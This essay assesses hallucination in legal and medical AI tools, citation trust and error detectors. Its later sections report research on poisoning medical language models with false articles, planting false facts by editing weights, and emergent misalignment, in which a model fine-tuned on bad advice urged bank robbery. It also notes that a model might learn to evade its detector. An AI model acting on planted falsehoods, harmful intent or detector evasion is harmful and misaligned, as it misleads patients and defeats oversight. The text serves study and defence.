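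Both criticisms were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' request for access to AI-Assisted Research, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). The company granted access after the study came out. The researchers ran their questions on the product in late May and added the results, which were worse than those for Lexis+ AI. They also rechecked every answer they had marked as hallucinated, which barely changed the results.

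Thomson Reuters then objected that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Counting incomplete answers as failures can explain only part of the difference from 42%, because Westlaw would still have scored only about 67% if all its incomplete answers had counted as accurate. The rest must come from the choice of questions or the way each side marked the answers.

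Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were deliberately difficult and don't represent everything lawyers ask. Their hallucination rates are therefore better evidence that retrieval hasn't eliminated hallucinations than of how often a typical lawyer will encounter one.

Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, wrote that many customers had chosen Westlaw after comparing it side by side with other tools. Such choices are weak evidence of accuracy unless the customers check the sources. Crowd workers also gave high ratings to the models that imitated ChatGPT, but missed many of their errors.

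In a later post, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) preferred the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. He also asked, reasonably, how much harm errors do and whether an answer with an error can still be useful. Magesh and colleagues, for example, count a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, though they agree it might help a lawyer begin her research.

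LexisNexis responded in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it did not promise perfection, only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues reply that this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. Such a guarantee would have kept *Booth v. Allstate* out of the *Lacey* brief, but not the invented quotation from *National Steel Products*, which is a real case.

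### Retrieval or specialist training

The study compared the legal products with GPT-4, which had no access to a legal library. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer a question, their answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the main known difference between the two is retrieval, and the comparison does not test fine-tuning. The vendors publish few technical details, though, and any of them may have trained its model further or added other checks. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have increased its errors and made the legal products look better.

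The results are also from spring 2024. LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool before the updated preprint appeared, and general models have improved a lot since then. The rates may no longer apply, although a newer model could still misread a judgment such as *Robers*.

### Do medical citations support the answers?

Medical auditors face the same difficulty, that a working link is not enough. For *Prompt matters*, which evaluated chatbots' answers about Peyronie's disease, two reviewers checked every source that a chatbot cited. They allowed for four outcomes:

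- The source was real and contained the information.
- The source was real but did not contain the information.
- The link led to a different source from the one named, but that source contained the information.
- The source was invented, and so was the information.

A program that tests only whether links work could not tell the first three outcomes apart. A claim can be true and supported even when its citation is faulty, as in the third outcome.

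SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cited sources supported the individual medical statements in models' answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, it found that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval. Full support is harder to achieve in long answers because they are more likely to contain at least one flaw, as with Med-PaLM. A reader therefore needs to know whether a published rate refers to statements or to whole answers.

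Clinical tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate's assistant are the nearest medical equivalents of Lexis+ AI. Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models outperformed commercial clinical tools on medical benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that specialisation alone makes a clinical product more accurate. But a tool with a lower score could still be safer in practice if its references helped doctors catch more of its errors. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning.

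Some doctors use references to check answers, but not always in a way that would reveal when a source doesn't support the claim. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, which reports interviews with physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, some said that checking the references reassured them about an answer's quality. One preferred the chatbot Perplexity because he could see which sources it used. He could then reject an answer based on an unreliable website, but he would have to read the cited article to catch a false claim attributed to a respected journal.

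Other doctors in the study relied on their own knowledge or on whether an answer looked right. These checks catch strange answers but not plausible errors, as the mammogram results suggest.

Patients have fewer ways to check a chatbot's answers. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that invented references can make an answer seem more legitimate to patients than it is. It also notes that chatbots often give no references unless asked, which makes their advice hard to assess. Even when a reference is accurate, a patient may be unable to access the journal or understand the article.

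### Medical chatbots on public platforms

Anyone can publish a customised medical chatbot in OpenAI's online store. The developer chooses its name, description and instructions, and can add tools such as web search, but doesn't retrain the underlying model. These chatbots are therefore specialised more in how they are presented than in how they are trained.

*Do No Harm?* identified 6,233 medical chatbots in January 2026, 71% of which could search the web. The study tested 1,500 of them, including the 1,000 with the most conversations, on diagnostic questions from a medical exam. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 1 on qualities including factual accuracy, completeness and the reliability of its citations. Human reviewers checked a sample of 300 chatbots and agreed with the automatic scoring at least 90% of the time.

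About a quarter of the chatbots scored 0.8 or lower. Popular ones were not clearly better: 25% of the most-used group scored below 0.8, compared with 22% of the middle group and 30% of the least-used. Five chatbots scored zero because they declined to give medical advice, so a low score didn't always mean a false answer. Declining might be the safest response for some patients.

Among the 1,000 most-used chatbots, the score had almost no correlation with the number of conversations (−0.03) or with reviews (−0.03 for positive ones and −0.04 for negative ones). The researchers conclude that users rarely recognise or penalise clinical errors, which may be true, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. The review figures rise almost perfectly in line with the number of conversations, so they seem to be counts, which mostly measure popularity. Most chatbots also had similar, high scores,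 which makes any correlation harder to find, and users may have asked about matters quite unlike the exam questions.

Users have little other information for judging the chatbots. Over 90% had no ratings, and the store doesn't show whether a developer has any medical expertise. One developer had published 690 of the chatbots.

The same study tested ten open medical models, which averaged 0.46, compared with 0.92 for the customised chatbots. Galactica, a science model whose public demo Meta withdrew in 2022, scored highest of the ten, at 0.65. The open models date from 2022 to 2024, and most have 7 to 13 billion weights, so size and age could again explain the gap.

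### Do citations make people trust an answer?

Readers may trust an answer more when it cites a source, even if they don't open the source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Some of the groups with citations saw web pages relevant to the answer, and others saw pages taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

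People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers less when the citations were random than when they were relevant.

The researchers also report that even random citations increased trust compared with no citations, but the evidence for this in the main text is less clear. The only direct comparison there uses answers whose random citations people had checked. Average trust was 7.55 for those answers and 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Random citations therefore seem to lose their advantage when people check them.

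Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation's number, which displayed the web address, counted as a check. Participants opened and read a cited page for at most that share of answers, and probably for a smaller one. Even if every check had exposed a bad citation, they would have caught only about one in ten.

Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or they may have become suspicious after seeing an irrelevant address. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

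Lawyers and doctors may well check more often than the participants, who earned two dollars and had nothing at stake in the answers. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, although the lawyers in *Lacey* did not check.

Ding and colleagues also did not measure whether the answers were true. Even their relevant citations were the top results of a web search for text the chatbot had already written, and nobody confirmed that the pages supported it. The experiment shows that citations can increase trust, but not how many more errors people accept because of them.

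References may still reduce uncaught errors overall, in line with the earlier research in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, and those who saw five were more likely to check than those who saw one. Wilner could find the false authorities in the *Lacey* brief because it named cases he could look up.

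## Automatic checks on specialist answers

People in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked the citations of fewer than one answer in ten. Software could check every answer, and if it could detect errors that sound right, it would catch much of what laypeople miss. Specialist training might help by teaching the software about the field. It might also make no difference, or leave the software as likely as a reader to accept errors written in professional prose.

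### False answers that had already fooled other models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested language models as checkers of medical answers in *MedHallu*. They took 10,000 questions with correct answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on medical papers. They gave Qwen 2.5 14B, a general model from Alibaba, each question with its correct answer and the supporting passage, and had it write a false answer about as long as the correct one.

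Three other general models then compared the false answer with the correct one, without seeing the passage, and chose the one that looked more accurate. The researchers called a false answer hard if it fooled all three models, medium if it fooled two and easy if it fooled one. If it fooled none, Qwen tried again. After several failures, the researchers kept the false answer closest to the correct one and labelled it easy. The tiers are therefore based on how well the answers fool language models, and people may find different answers convincing.

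In the main test, each checker had to decide whether an answer was hallucinated. These are the F1 scores for GPT-4o, a small general model and four medical ones:

| Checker | All answers, no passage | Hard answers, no passage | All answers, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
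| Med42 8B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that general models are better at this task. The general models were clearly better when given the passage, averaging 0.78 (excluding GPT-4o) compared with 0.66 for the medical models. Without the passage, the averages were almost equal (0.53 and 0.52), and the medical models did slightly better on the hard answers.

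F1 can also be misleadingly high for a checker that flags too many answers. If half of the answers were false, as the design suggests, a checker that flagged every answer would score 0.67. Without the passage, only GPT-4o scored higher than that.

This matters for the most informative comparison, between UltraMedical and Llama 3.1 8B, which belong to the same family. Without the passage, UltraMedical has the higher F1, but the published precision and F1 imply that it caught about 59% of the false answers and flagged 31% of the correct ones, while Llama caught 39% and flagged 10%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7 for UltraMedical and 1.0 for Llama. UltraMedical therefore caught more errors because it flagged more answers overall, even though it was worse at telling false answers from correct ones. With the passage, Llama was again slightly more sensitive (1.6 against 1.5).

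*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related weakness in UltraMedical, which did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The researchers attribute this to too much emphasis on the parts of the model that respond to jargon, not to a reorganisation of its stored knowledge.

### What makes a false answer hard to catch

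To see what fooled the checkers, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 false answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Answers in the same group usually either all fooled the checker or all failed to, which suggests that the claim mattered more than its wording. The groups that fooled checkers were only slightly closer in meaning to the correct answer than those that didn't (average similarity of 0.715 compared with 0.696).

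One small general model caught 77% of the answers with fabricated evidence, based on only about 50 answers, but only 54% of those that left out essential information. The lower rate partly reflects a broad definition of hallucination that includes incomplete answers. One such answer to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat is "Penicillin kills bacteria". This is true, so accepting it is not a factual mistake, although a patient might need the missing detail.

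### False claims in clinical documents

Software may also accept false claims too readily when the text looks professional. To test this, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in a study in The Lancet Digital Health, gave language models medical texts that each contained false information and asked whether anything in them was wrong. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital where the study's leaders work, reports nine models and over a million prompts.

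The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that they accepted 46.1% of those in hospital discharge notes and 8.9% of those in Reddit posts. The Straits Times reports in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* that Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

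The gap between the notes and the posts is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two sets contained different kinds of false claims. For *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one invented recommendation into each real discharge note, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed gullet. The 140 social media posts contained rumours already in circulation, including one about rectal garlic. The models' training data may have included corrections of those rumours. The models also accepted few of the false claims in short simulated clinical cases, so a clinical setting alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the result for the notes.

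A better test of framing kept the claim the same and changed only how the prompt introduced it. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt said a senior doctor endorsed the claim, and fell to about one in eight when it said many people supported the claim. Professional authority therefore made the models more likely to accept the claim, but by far less than the gap between notes and posts suggests.

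According to the Lancet comment, medical models did consistently worse than general ones. Size could explain part of this. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while models with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Gemma 3 4B, a small general model, was one of the worst and accepted about 64%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. Since every text contained a false claim, the acceptance rate can't distinguish a model that identifies false claims from one that rejects everything.

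### Training a model to find errors

Medical models such as UltraMedical learn mainly to answer medical questions. Training models to check for errors has produced clearer gains. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, used QLoRA to train Llama 3 70B, a general model, to find errors in chest X-ray reports.

The training and test data contained 1,135 pairs of reports, one correct and one with errors added by GPT-4. In 307 pairs, the correct report came from a real patient. GPT-4 wrote the correct report in the rest. There were four kinds of error. A negation error reverses whether a finding is present, such as by changing "no evidence of emphysema" to "evidence of emphysema". A left/right error puts a finding on the wrong side. An interval change error misreports how a finding has changed since an earlier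 scan. A transcription error replaces a term with one that sounds similar, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion".

In this table, each cell gives the share of errors caught first and the share of flags that were right second:

| Error | Llama 3 70B | Fine-tuned Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 59%, 80% | 69%, 87% | 75%, 73% |
| Left/right | 89%, 51% | 72%, 83% | 85%, 77% |
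| Interval change | 61%, 50% | 64%, 91% | 64%, 66% |
| Transcription | 17%, 73% | 76%, 91% | 39%, 89% |

Fine-tuning raised macro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.78, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4. Most of the gain in errors caught came from transcription errors, the kind that Google blamed for "basilar ganglia". For left/right errors, the fine-tuned model raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors than before. Even a fine-tuned version with eight billion weights scored 0.75 overall, so training mattered more than size.

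The test may overstate how well the proofreading model would do in a hospital. GPT-4 wrote the errors in both the training and test data, so the model may partly have learned to recognise patterns typical of GPT-4. Two radiologists checked a sample of the synthetic reports and confirmed the intended error in 95% of those meant to contain a left/right error, but only 63% of those meant to contain a negation error.

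Sun and colleagues then ran the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both saw the error in 99 reports, and only one saw it in another 64, almost a third of the sample. They didn't review any reports that the models had passed, so we can't tell from this study how many real errors the proofreader misses.

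In the Radiological Society of North America's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, Yifan Peng, who led the work, says he imagines radiologists working with an LLM proofreader. A patient could also use one to find a report that mentions the right lung in one section and the left in another. But the model reads only the text, so it would miss the error in a report that consistently described the wrong lung.

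### Medical background and practice at checking

A much smaller experiment helps separate knowledge of a field from practice at checking. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) tested detectors on SciFact, where they had to decide whether the evidence paired with each biomedical claim supported or contradicted it.

They used two small language models. DeBERTa is general, while PubMedBERT learned from medical papers before any training as a detector. A DeBERTa detector trained only on general examples scored an F1 of 0.52, and PubMedBERT trained on 484 SciFact examples scored 0.63. The published scores imply these counts for the 106 test claims:

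| Detector and training examples | False claims caught, of 37 | True claims flagged, of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, general | 37 | 69 |
| DeBERTa, SciFact | 20 | 25 |
| DeBERTa, general then SciFact | 32 | 51 |
| PubMedBERT, SciFact | 21 | 9 |

The general detector scored 0.52 by flagging everything, which is the opposite failure to that of the models that accepted false claims in discharge notes. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the technical vocabulary and cautious wording of scientific claims were unlike anything in the detector's training.

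PubMedBERT caught only one more false claim than the DeBERTa detector with the same SciFact training, but it wrongly flagged far fewer true ones, so medical background helped it recognise true claims in this test. It still missed 16 of the 37 false claims, and all of these differences are uncertain because the test had so few claims. Medical background also wasn't enough for reliable detection in the radiology study, where BiomedBERT, a similar small medical model, scored 0.66 after fine-tuning on the same reports as Llama.

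Results from newer models also suggest that training a model to check answers helps. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes detectors built by training Qwen 3.5 models on medical hallucinations. In the developers' own results, the detectors outperformed models of the same size without this training, on average across five medical datasets. One measure required a detector to accept a supported answer and reject a hallucinated one to the same question, so a detector couldn't score well on it by flagging everything.

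By contrast, *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) found that medical models that read images did worse on a hallucination test than general models of the same size. One comparison was between MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, which have different base models, so medical training may not explain the difference.

A detector can work well on the kind of question it was trained on and fail on others. *Readable but Not Controllable* built detectors for BioMistral's hallucinations and tested each on four sets of medical questions. One detector scored 0.95 on the type of PubMedQA question it was trained on but 0.47 on American medical exam questions, where guessing would score about 0.5. A hospital would therefore need to test a detector on its own material.

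Developers can also use a detector to train the model that writes the answers. Chundru and Biswas rewarded a small model for preferring correct answers to hallucinated ones, and the share of its answers that their detector flagged fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. But they acknowledge that the detector was trained on the same collection of examples as the model. Some of the fall could have come from the model learning to make errors that the detector misses, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to make errors that human raters accepted.

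### Comparing an answer with its source

Supplying the right passage helped most checkers in *MedHallu* more than any difference in training did. Llama 3.1 8B caught about 39% of false answers without the passage and 82% with it. OpenBioLLM got worse, although Pandit and colleagues say that every model improved.

How much the source text helps a detector depends on the task. When Chundru and Biswas removed it from a general test of their detector, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on short factual questions. They suggest that the false answers to these questions contained implausible names or numbers. The detector may also have learned to recognise how ChatGPT, which wrote the false answers, tends to write them. In either case, a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the detector can catch errors that look plausible.

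Simple automatic checks tend to miss subtle errors. *HalluCXR* (2026) used keywords to check what models wrote about chest X-rays, and compared the results with a language model's verdicts. At least 98.6% of the keyword program's flags were right, but it missed between 15% and 33% of the faulty answers, including some with mistakes in reasoning. If a hospital corrected everything the program flagged, the errors left for doctors would be harder to find on average.

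Comparing an answer with its source also can't reveal errors in the source. If a discharge note recommends cold milk for a bleeding gullet, a summary that repeats the advice is faithful to the note but wrong. *MedHallu*'s checkers were also given the exact passage that answered the question, whereas a real checker has to find it. Models that search for themselves still make many errors. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test designed to be difficult, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal cases. For the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, search slightly raised the rate on legal cases, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

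A layperson can use this method without special software by giving a general chatbot the answer and the source, asking which sentence supports each claim, and then reading those sentences. They still need a trustworthy source that applies to their case. Even with such a source, the program's verdict can't replace reading the sentences, because such programs agreed only weakly with people about scientific claims.

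### Repeated answers and stated confidence

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, so disagreement among its answers can be a warning. One measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Five answers that all mean the same have an entropy of 0. If four agree and one differs it is 0.5, and if all five differ it is 1.6.

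*HalluScan* (2026) compared several detection methods on small general models and found this one, with five answers per question, the most reliable across settings. Detection was still poor overall, with an average AUC across all methods and models of 0.66 on common-sense questions and only 0.55 on open factual ones.

Repeating a question doesn't catch errors that a model makes consistently, which may include invented amounts like those that recurred in Li and Liu's financial summaries. Specialist training could weaken this check if it teaches a model stock phrases and figures. Anyone can ask a question several times in separate conversations, but for a layperson only disagreement between the answers is informative.

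A product could also display the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could. The raw numbers are often too high, and a developer can correct them by temperature scaling:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z ÷ T))

where z is the model's raw score for its verdict and T is a number chosen to make its confidence match its actual accuracy. Chundru and Biswas's detector needed a T of 1.69, which turns a stated 95% into about 85%. The correction changes every score but never the verdict, so the detector catches exactly the same errors at its usual threshold.

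Checking a model's stated confidence misses errors made with high confidence. UltraMedical's overconfidence about jargon suggests that specialist training can make such errors more common. A layperson could easily use a confidence percentage next to each answer, but only if the developer had checked its accuracy on similar questions. Asking a chatbot how confident it is only produces more text, which may not match the model's internal confidence.

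### Checkers that can say "not sure"

Pandit and colleagues also let their checkers skip answers, which made the checkers more reliable but left about two thirds of the answers for someone else to assess. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 34% of the answers, and its F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.80. Qwen 2.5 14B gave a verdict on 28%, and its F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.76.

The researchers report that medical models rarely chose "not sure". BioMistral and OpenBioLLM judged more than 99% of the answers, but some general models chose "not sure" almost as rarely, including Llama 3.1 8B, which judged 98%. UltraMedical, another medical model, judged only 70%. Its F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.59 when it could decline, so the answers it declined to judge were apparently not the ones it was most likely to misjudge.

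These checkers only received a new option in their instructions. Training a model to decline can do more, as Gekhman and colleagues showed for question-answering models. Neither method catches errors that the model treats as correct. Whether a model declines also depends on how the request is worded. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) found that models often comply with illogical medical requests even when they have the knowledge needed to identify the flaw. A patient who asks a chatbot to confirm that a treatment is safe may therefore get a less reliable check than one who asks whether anything in the advice is wrong. Laypeople can easily understand "not sure", but they may start to ignore it if it appears on most answers.

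### Naming the error

A critic, a model that describes the flaws in an answer, could show a layperson what to look up, which a general warning that the answer is wrong doesn't do. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduced five datasets for testing critics, covering medicine, law, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had marked the errors, so the researchers could test whether a critic found the real error or rejected the answer for a bad reason.

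Recognising that an answer is flawed turned out to be a different skill from naming the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at recognising flawed answers, but much worse at saying what was wrong with them.

Clinicians also struggled to find errors in GPT-4's long answers to one set of medical exam questions. They could search the web and took a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians accepted 92% of the correct answers but caught only 44% of the flawed ones. Their description of the error matched the reference for 34% of the flawed answers tested. Almost all of the models did better at both judging the answers and describing the errors.

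The questions were unusually hard because the researchers had chosen them so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Most of the clinicians were British, but the answer key followed American practice. On programming tasks, both people and models often missed faulty reasoning when it led to a correct verdict. Errors inside Med-PaLM's broadly right answers pose a similar problem.

Critics can help people find errors. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But a criticism can be wrong, and a layperson may be unable to tell. Criticisms are most useful when they point to something a layperson can verify, such as a sentence in a leaflet or a contradiction between two parts of a report.

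Summaries of ordinary text are easier to check than medical or scientific arguments. One of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets would allow a harder test. Experts reviewed false explanations for 191 science questions and rewrote most of them to fool non-experts who had time to search the web. Researchers could measure how many of these errors laypeople catch with and without a critic, but Recchia and colleagues tested only models and experts.

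## Models trained on corrupted specialist data

Researchers who put errors into a model themselves can check which ones a test misses. Several teams have done this by training models on false text or bad professional advice, or by altering a model's weights directly. Standard tests often missed these changes. None of these experiments measured whether patients or professionals would have noticed the errors.

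### False medical text in the training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on the Pile, a public collection that includes medical papers and ordinary web pages. They replaced a small share of the text with false medical articles, then had people review what the models wrote about the affected topics.

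The smallest share of corrupted training data that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, in a model with four billion weights. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this was one million of 100 billion tokens, in about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and that harmful content rose by 4.8%. The misinformation made up a larger share of the text about vaccines, because most of the other tokens were about other subjects. For a rarely mentioned drug, 2,000 false articles could outnumber the true ones.

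The corrupted models scored about as well as uncorrupted ones on standard benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. With only 1.3 or 4 billion weights, they may already have been scoring close to chance, so false articles could not lower their scores much. Even PMC-LLaMA, which is larger and has medical training, does barely better than guessing on MedMCQA.

GPT-4o is much more capable, so this objection doesn't apply to it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on corrupted medical data scored close to clean versions on the same three benchmarks.

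### Why exam scores hardly move

A benchmark covers a whole field, so a few wrong facts have little effect on the total. MedQA's English test set has 1,273 questions. If a false belief about one drug costs a model three of them, its score falls by 0.24 percentage points. The standard error of a score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For a model that gets 60% right, this is about 1.4 points, nearly six times the drop.

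The same arithmetic applies to errors that nobody planted. MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 on exams, but that is weak evidence that it gives the right dose for a particular drug. A hospital would have to ask the model about that drug to find out.

A large fall in a benchmark score can be misleading too. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained copies of Qwen3.5 9B on false statements about capital cities or the spleen. They trained other copies on matching true statements, then gave them all MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. These are the changes from the original model's score, in percentage points:

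| Topic | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | −4.1 | −4.4 |
| Spleen | −7.8 | −8.0 |

Nearly all of the loss came from narrow training itself, whether or not the statements were true. Even the scores for single subjects were hard to interpret, because anatomy fell by 15.6 points after training on false statements about the spleen but also by 10.4 points after training on false statements about capital cities.

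### False facts in related answers

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false facts by directly changing about 1% of a model's weights. They used 1,025 biomedical facts and four open models with six to eight billion weights, including the medical model Meditron. One false fact was that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it treats high blood sugar.

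The models became more likely to give the false answer, even when the researchers rephrased the question. The false facts also affected longer answers on related topics. The researchers planted the claim that nitroprusside, a drug for high blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, and the model repeated it in several contexts.

To test general performance, Han and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

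perplexity = exp(−average log P(next word | preceding words))

Perplexity didn't change. But it averages over every word in a sample, so a single false claim would hardly affect it, however dangerous the claim was. The result shows that the models could still predict ordinary text, which they could do even while making many factual errors.

Exam questions can reveal planted errors, though, if they cover the altered facts. The researchers wrote 1,048 false statements, each related to a question from the American medical licensing exam, and used them to alter Llama 3 8B. The altered model's answers differed from the original's 36% of the time. This isn't an error rate, because some of the original answers may already have been wrong.

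Errors from ordinary training may be easier to notice than errors from editing a model's weights directly. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the false statements instead, it learned them less well and its answers to unrelated questions changed more.

### Correct answers that lead to wrong decisions

Asking directly about the altered fact doesn't always reveal the damage either. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then tested them with seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule used the model's answers to pick one of eight cities.

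In direct tests, the models preferred the planted capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, their answers led to it only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements. Training on false statements also caused other mistakes. Gemma 2 9B's answers led to the right city 61.7% of the time after this training, compared with 88.1% after training on true statements, and the planted capital accounted for only about 10 points of that 26-point gap.

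The researchers then tried to repair one of the models by training it on the true capitals. Afterward, it preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but got only 10.8% of the games right, below the 12.5% expected from picking at random. A model given the same corrective training without the earlier false training got 88.4% right. When the original false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, the model got 82.7% right after correction.

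The repair was tested on few models and facts, and a guessing game is very different from a medical consultation. Still, a developer who corrects a fact and checks only that the model can state it might wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

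Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for the false figure would have missed the other 8. In a further test, the training text gave the correct figure of 24 but described the charges as "arrests for arson". After this training, 58% of the models' answers included the false claim of arson arrests. Checking figures against a source would work well on Li and Liu's financial summaries, but it would miss false claims that contain correct figures.

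### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed a defence that checks each medical claim in an answer against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. GPT-4 first reduces the answer to short claims that each relate two medical concepts. A program then looks for the closest match to each claim among 416,302 relationships drawn from the medical literature, and flags the answer if the graph doesn't support one of them.

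The program mishandled negation at first. It matched the true statement "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to the claim that aspirin does treat it, and marked the statement as false because that claim isn't in the graph. The researchers added a separate step to detect negation.

The finished check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 85.7%. These figures look better than they are, because most of the test passages were harmful. The share can be worked out from the published results:

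share harmful = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

With an accuracy of 78.1%, the share of harmful passages works out to about 71%, so a checker that flagged every passage would have had an F1 of about 83%. The same figures imply that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless passages.

Harmful passages would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If 50 in 1,000 were harmful and the check performed equally well, it would catch 46 and also flag more than 500 harmless passages. Only about 8% of its warnings would be right, and a doctor would soon learn to ignore them. A larger graph might help, since the program flags true claims that are missing from the graph.

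Alber and colleagues also tried three common remedies on corrupted models. They prompted one model to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied it with PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful answers. The last result matters most for specialist models because it suggests that medical fine-tuning may not remove falsehoods a base model has already learned. However, the researchers call these tests rudimentary, and their models had not been trained to follow instructions, which would have made the first two remedies less effective.

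*SCOUT* (2025) tested four earlier defences on small medical chatbots corrupted in a different way. The attack succeeded 76% of the time on average with no defence, 49% to 63% with the earlier defences, and 30% with the paper's own method. The researchers had an interest in showing that their method was better. These defences also seem designed for attacks triggered by a hidden cue in the prompt, but a model that has learned a false fact needs no cue to repeat it.

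### Bad advice that affects other subjects

Training on bad advice in one field can also make a model behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests with bad answers from a single field, such as health, law or personal finance. Some training sets contained absurd answers, such as telling people never to see a doctor, while others contained subtly wrong answers with more technical detail. Control models learned from correct answers.

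The researchers then asked the models 44 questions on various subjects, such as what they would do if they ruled the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on each kind of bad advice gave a substantial number of these answers, while those trained on correct advice did not. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

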